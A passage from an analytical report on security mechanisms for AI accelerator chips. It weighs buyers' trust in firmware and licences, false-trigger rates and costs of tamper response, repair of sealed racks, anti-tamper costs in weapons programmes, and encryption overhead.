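| Tamper response that disables the chip | The enclosure holds it | Anyone who sets off the sensors, by accident or on purpose | That no hidden timer or signal can also set it off |

A location check requires the least trust from the buyer, provided the firmware does only what the manufacturer says it does. A licence requires the most, because it is meant to let someone other than the owner decide whether the chip runs. Tamper response falls between them, since nobody should be able to trigger it remotely in the flexHEG design, but the buyer has to trust that the manufacturer built it that way.

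Researchers have proposed three main ways to reduce the need for trust, and each leaves a gap.

*Open designs* would let a buyer's engineers read what the security parts should do. Petrie and Aarne suggest this for the guarantee processor, whose design is small enough to publish separately from the accelerator's. Publication does not prove that the delivered chip matches the design. A buyer also cannot rely on the chip's own report of its firmware, since a chip could be built to return whatever fingerprint the buyer expects. The accelerator's design would stay secret, because Nvidia does not want to give it to competitors.

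*Shared control*, in which several parties sign each licence, protects the buyer only if it also covers firmware. If five governments share the licensing key but one company can sign an update that changes the licence check, that company and the government it answers to still have the final say.

*Supply-chain inspection*, in which governments compare randomly chosen chips with the approved design, works best against a saboteur who altered some chips during manufacture. If the backdoor is in the approved design itself, inspectors would have to recognise it among tens of billions of transistors.

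A large government might combine all three, but most buyers could not. A cloud company in Malaysia cannot learn much by taking apart a modern GPU, so it would have to rely on Nvidia's reputation, contracts, and whatever its own government or an international body had managed to check.

Such a company may accept the mechanism if it gets more chips in return. Under the June amendment, Commerce would recommend where it could loosen export limits for chips with security mechanisms, and the original bill referred to "streamlined and larger shipments" for foreign partners. The offer is attractive as long as the alternatives are poor. When Transformer's article appeared in 2025, Huawei and other Chinese makers were still far behind in quality and scale. If they catch up, a buyer who distrusts American firmware could switch to Chinese chips, but would still need to know who holds the keys to them.

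## What tamper response would cost and how often it would trigger by mistake

Even a buyer who trusts whoever holds the keys has to pay for the protection and put up with false triggers. If a tamper response destroys hardware, the owner loses a working accelerator with every false trigger. A sealed enclosure also makes ordinary repairs harder. These drawbacks affect every owner, including the many who would never attack their own chips.

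### What can wipe a security card by accident

An honest owner can permanently disable a tamper-responsive device by accident. In the installation manual for the 4769, an HSM descended from the 4758, IBM (2021) warns that "tampering or accident" can trigger the sensors. The card then erases the key it needs to operate and never works again. The table lists IBM's limits, with an everyday event that might exceed each one.

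| Condition | IBM's limit for the 4769 | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature while running | 5 to 40 °C | The room's cooling fails |
| Temperature in storage | 1 to 60 °C | A warehouse freezes in winter |
| Temperature in shipping | −34 to 60 °C | A parked van heats up in the sun |
| Air pressure | At least 550 millibars, found at about 5,000 m | A card travels in an unpressurised aircraft |
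| Battery | Warning below 2.75 volts, dead below 2.0 | A card sits forgotten on a shelf |

These are the conditions IBM tells customers to maintain. The sensors presumably react somewhat outside them, but the manual does not give the thresholds. IBM set the lower shipping limit for the older 4764 at −15 °C, so the newer card can be shipped in colder weather.

During a battery change, the owner has to power the card through a USB cable, and a loose cable or a battery inserted backwards can erase the memory. The 4769 has no X-ray sensor, so an airport scanner should not wipe it. Designers can prevent any type of false trigger by leaving out the sensor responsible, but then they can't detect the attack it was meant to catch.

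Payment terminals can lock by accident too, for instance after a hard fall or when an internal battery runs down, and the shop has to exchange them. Manufacturers could work out how often this happens from the units that customers return. IBM's manual gives no rate of accidental triggering for its cards, and Petrie and Aarne list "infrequent false positives" as a goal for flexHEG without giving a number, so any rate for accelerators is an assumption.

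The ten-day radio test by Staat and colleagues cannot fill this gap, because they chose a threshold that avoided false alarms. Even if they had fixed the threshold beforehand, ten days on one server would be far too short. When a test of *T* device-years produces no false triggers, the true yearly rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 / *T*.

Ten days of testing one enclosure is 0.027 device-years, too little to rule out more than 100 false alarms a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 device-years without a false alarm, such as 3,000 enclosures running for a year.

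An AI server would also be a harder environment than either of these devices. The IBM 4769 draws at most about 23 watts, while one B200 GPU can draw up to 1,200. In the radio test, the readings rose and fell with the processors' workload, and switching on the fans changed them abruptly. Staat and colleagues describe the resulting tradeoff, in which a sensitive threshold leads to needless shutdowns or ruined devices and a tolerant one misses attacks.

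### How many triggers would be real

Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators, and each has a 0.1% chance of a false trigger in a year. Suppose also that someone attacks one accelerator a year and that the sensors detect 99% of attacks. All these inputs are assumptions. The number of false triggers is

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 a year,

while the expected number of real detections is 0.99. The share of triggers that come from real attacks is therefore

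0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

Better sensors would barely change this, because even perfect ones would add only 0.01 real detections a year. Lowering the rate of false triggers would help much more, and so would knowing something about the owner.

| Assumptions | False triggers a year | Real detections a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.99 | 1% |
| False triggers ten times rarer | 10 | 0.99 | 9% |
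| The owner attacks 1,000 accelerators | About 100 | 990 | 91% |

A trigger is thus much more likely to indicate tampering in a data centre whose owner is trying to break the rules than in one whose owner follows them. A regulator who does not know which kind of owner it is dealing with can look at the total number of triggers in a year. If false triggers are independent, there will usually be between 80 and 120 of them a year. An owner who attacked ten accelerators could therefore attribute the extra triggers to chance, but one who attacked 1,000 could not.

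### Erasing keys or destroying chips

In the example, erasing keys appears much cheaper than destroying chips. If an accelerator costs $40,000, destroying 100 a year by mistake costs $4 million a year. If the response only erases keys, the owner loses the use of each accelerator until it gets a new key. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 generation costs a large cloud company $1.86 an hour to own and rents for $4.00 an hour. If issuing a new key takes two weeks, the lost time is worth about $625 to $1,344 per accelerator, or at most $134,400 for all 100.

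This saving exists only if someone is willing to issue new keys. IBM is not, so a false erasure on one of its cards is as permanent as destruction. An authority that accepted returned accelerators would have to find the one modified chip among about 100 unmodified ones. Inspecting 100 chips a year is affordable, but inspectors who nearly always find nothing may become careless.

If false triggers are rare, destroying the affected chips would cost little compared with the value of all the accelerators. At a false-trigger rate of 0.1% a year, the owner would lose about 0.4% of the hardware over four years. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in typical scenarios. To keep losses below 1% over four years, the false-trigger rate would have to be below 0.25% a year. If a rule is worth enforcing against a state, an expected loss of this size is not a strong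 reason to choose the milder response. Uncertainty about the rate is a better reason, because at 2% a year the owner would lose about 8% of the hardware over the same period.

### When a whole site triggers at once

The calculation so far treats false triggers as independent. But accelerators in the same building share their cooling, power and floor, so a single event could trigger all of them. A cooling failure might push every temperature sensor past its limit. Radio sensing can detect a cable that has moved, and an earthquake could move cables in every server. Batteries bought together may run down at about the same time, and one faulty update to the sensors' firmware could affect several sites on the same day.

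Suppose the 100,000 accelerators are divided equally among five sites, and each site has a 1-in-200 chance per year of an event that triggers everything inside. The expected loss is

5 × (1/200) × 20,000 = 500 accelerators a year,

five times the loss from separate accidents. Yet there is a 78% chance that ten years would pass without any such event. The owner could have an excellent record for a decade and then lose 20,000 accelerators, worth $800 million at the assumed price, in an afternoon.

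Erasing keys would also be expensive on this scale. If inspectors could check 100 accelerators a day, the last of the 20,000 would return to service after 200 days. The average wait would be about 100 days, costing roughly $190 million in lost computing time at rental prices. The owner would press the authority to skip the inspections, and skipping them would give a government a good opportunity to get modified chips accepted again.

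Designers and owners can make such events rarer. Like the IBM 4758, an accelerator could shut down at one temperature and trigger the tamper response only at a higher one. This would work well because accelerators produce most of their heat themselves and cool once they stop. Owners can stagger battery replacements. Designers can also require two different kinds of sensor to agree before anything irreversible happens, which helps as long as the same shock does not set off both.

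Another safeguard would block the response when many enclosures trigger together, on the assumption that the cause is an accident such as an earthquake. This would protect honest owners, but it would also give an openly hostile state a way to keep its accelerators, because a mass attack and a building-wide accident may look alike from inside an enclosure. Insurers would face a similar problem, since they would want to know whether a data centre was destroyed by an accident or an attack, and the evidence might be inside the destroyed hardware.

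### How often a sealed rack would need opening

Ordinary breakdowns would interrupt sealed hardware far more often than the assumed false triggers would. A rack contains many parts that can fail. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 has nine trays of network switches and 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs.

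Engineers at Meta have published some of the best recent failure data. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day during training on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the yearly number of hardware interruptions per GPU is

2.3 × 365 × 0.78 / (1,000 × 8) ≈ 0.082.

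For 72 GPUs that makes 5.9 a year, or one every two months.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times as many failures per GPU as in the first job. The larger cluster may be less reliable, or the servers in the first job may have had fewer than eight GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for a cluster of that size. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) counts repairs directly, and reports that the operators of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs replaced eight parts in a year. The table scales each figure to a rack and to a single chip.

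| Data | What it counts | Rack of 72 chips | Single chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from hardware | 5.9 a year | One in 12 years |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | All failures | 21 a year | One in 3.4 years |
| *From Detection to Recovery*, 100,000 GPUs | All failures | 13 a year | One in 5.7 years |
| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 GPUs | Parts replaced | 4.5 a year | One in 16 years |

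The first three rows overstate how often anyone would need to open the enclosure, because restarting the machine clears many faults. Only 14% of the incidents in *DumpsterCluster* required a new part. If the same share applied to all the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a sealed rack would need opening about once a year.

That may be too optimistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the AI developers' own system automatically resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures, but automatic recovery can mean moving the work to healthy machines and leaving the broken one to be repaired later. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a finding that 2–5% of hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed each month and that many failures needed vendor repair. If that rate applies to eight-GPU servers, a group of 72 GPUs would have two to five failures a year.

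A reasonable range for a sealed rack is therefore one to six openings a year. None of these figures comes from NVL72 racks, which have liquid cooling and many more connections between GPUs, and may well be less reliable. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists among its topics the GB200's unreliability and downtime from the backplane, which connects the rack's trays.

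A single sealed chip does much better than the table suggests, because many of the failing parts would be outside its enclosure. Problems with the GPU's processor and memory caused 31% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. A sealed chip would have one of these problems about once in 30 years, and a restart would fix some of them. Technicians could still replace cables, network cards and power supplies. When the chip itself fails, they would normally replace it anyway, so sealing it makes little difference to repairs.

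If 100,000 accelerators are kept in sealed racks and each rack is opened one to six times a year, someone the regulator trusts would have to make between four and 23 visits a day. Each visit gives a disloyal technician a chance to alter the hardware, and may also delay the repair. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that in a training cluster with about 2,000 accelerators, the schedules of outside accelerator technicians were the main limit on how quickly machines could be repaired. Having to schedule an inspector too would make the wait longer.

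### Spare chips in place of repairs

An owner can avoid most of these visits by leaving broken accelerators in place and using spares. If 1% of accelerators fail permanently each year, close to the one GPU in 128 that *DumpsterCluster* records, a rack of 72 would lose about three over four years. If the owner needs only 66 and keeps six as spares, the rack has about a 98% chance of still having enough working accelerators after four years. The spares are 8% of the rack, similar to the 10% extra capacity that the *DumpsterCluster* operators set aside.

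Spare GPUs do not help when another part fails. Five of the eight parts replaced in *DumpsterCluster* were CPUs. In an NVL72, a CPU failure could make the two GPUs beside it unusable, so it would be safer to count spares in whole trays. The switches have some redundancy because every GPU has 18 links, one to each switch chip. If one switch chip fails and the rack can keep running, each GPU loses only about 6% of its NVLink bandwidth. The coolant pipes have no such backup, and a leak might force someone to open the whole rack.

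Sealing each tray separately would be a compromise. Technicians could replace a failed four-GPU tray and send the old one, unopened, to an authorised workshop. On the 5.9-a-year estimate, each tray would need replacing about once in three years. The connectors between trays would be outside the enclosures, so the data passing through them would need encryption.

AI developers are already making their software more tolerant of broken hardware, for reasons unrelated to security. Large training runs usually need every GPU to work, so one failure stops the whole run. At 100,000 GPUs, recovery took ten minutes out of every 18, leaving 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues divided the GPUs into groups so that the rest could continue while one group recovered. This cut the pause to three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%. Such software also makes a sealed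 rack much easier to use when some of its GPUs are dead.

### What anti-tamper work cost in weapons programmes

The cost of protecting an accelerator is hard to estimate from the prices of existing secure devices. An HSM typically costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, a payment terminal a few hundred, and a smartcard a few dollars or less. Those prices cover the processor, software, certification and support as well as the tamper protection, and none of these devices has to remove a kilowatt of heat.

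Weapons programmes offer a closer comparison, because engineers had to add protection to expensive equipment that already had another purpose. In 1999 the US Department of Defense told the military services to protect critical technology that an enemy might capture or a foreign buyer might take apart. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that this was often slow and expensive. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) describes several programmes without naming them:

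| Programme | Cost of protection | Effect on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| An upgrade with a protected receiver | $31 million, or 10% of total unit cost | Not given |
| A programme without enough money for the work | $56 million, or 10% of its budget | Work waited for separate funding |
| A contract to design, install and test protection | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 per unit | Contributed to a six-month delay |
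| Protection for two critical technologies | $87 million, half of it for testing | Perhaps five years to apply |
| An international programme | Not yet estimated | 60 days' delay, waiting for the estimate |

Some protective measures damaged the systems they were supposed to protect. One programme discovered just before production that a coating made its system malfunction. Another had the same problem with a different coating and asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. A third programme needed a technique for miniature parts that was due in 2002 but had been delayed until 2006. In the meantime, the programme relied on American personnel and locked rooms.

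In 2004, officials told GAO that tamper protection was cheaper when programmes planned for it from the start. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that managers still lacked tools to estimate the cost or to decide how much protection was enough. It warned that adding stronger protection later could raise costs and reduce performance. That warning is a reason to be cautious about fitting enclosures to accelerators companies already own, even though retrofitting is the fastest way to cover them.

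GAO chose these programmes to illustrate different situations, and the Department of Defense had not collected costs systematically, so 10% is not an average. Accelerators are also made in larger numbers, which lowers the fixed cost per unit. Spreading $87 million over 100,000 accelerators adds $870 to each, or $87 if a million are made. The cost of making each unit does not fall in the same way. An extra $3,372 per unit, not adjusted for inflation, would be about 8% of the price of a $40,000 accelerator.

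### What accelerator buyers might pay

For accelerators, Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of research but not the price of a finished enclosure. They guess that AI developers would sometimes accept an added cost above the usual 1–2% of the hardware price: 5% if regulation required it, and 20% if leaders strongly supported the project. For 100,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, 1% is $40 million, 5% is $200 million and 20% is $800 million. O'Gara and colleagues say that cost, the effect on operations and the time needed for large-scale development are important considerations, but they give no dollar estimates.

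The weapons figures suggest that a limit of 1–2% would be hard to meet, at least for the first generation. A 5% limit is more plausible if manufacturers design the protection into a product that sells in large numbers. But the limit has to cover the enclosure, the spare chips, the inspectors and the accelerators lost to false triggers, and in a sealed rack the spares alone could exceed 5%.

### The cost of encrypting what leaves the enclosure

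A smaller enclosure needs fewer spares but leaves more of the connections exposed. To stop the owner from reading or changing the data on them, the hardware has to encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power this would take. Their method needs about 50 operations to encrypt each byte with the AES-256 cipher, and about 25 more to let the receiver check that nobody has altered it. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> simple operations a second. For a connection carrying *B* bytes a second, the share of computing power is

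75 × *B* / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>).

| Connection | Data per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe, which leads to the CPU and the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 gigabytes | 3.4% |
| The GPU's own memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11.4% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed sum for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but their result of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes.

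These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they leave out delay, which matters when thousands of GPUs wait for one another. The H100 can already encrypt PCIe traffic, but this makes it slower to respond. A chip with dedicated encryption circuits would give up some space and power, but its main computing units could run at full speed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor too slow to encrypt everything could instead authenticate a random sample of the data, which would reveal tampering with a small fraction of the overhead but would not keep the data secret.

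The memory figure applies only if the memory is outside the enclosure. On an H100, the memory is in the same package as the processor, so one enclosure can cover both. A sealed package would then need to encrypt only NVLink and PCIe traffic, which would use about 4% of its computing power. A sealed rack keeps NVLink inside and avoids most of that overhead, but in the earlier example 8% of its accelerators are reserved as spares. Nvidia's Rubin racks already encrypt NVLink, so encrypting it for a chip-sized enclosure would add little overhead for their buyers.
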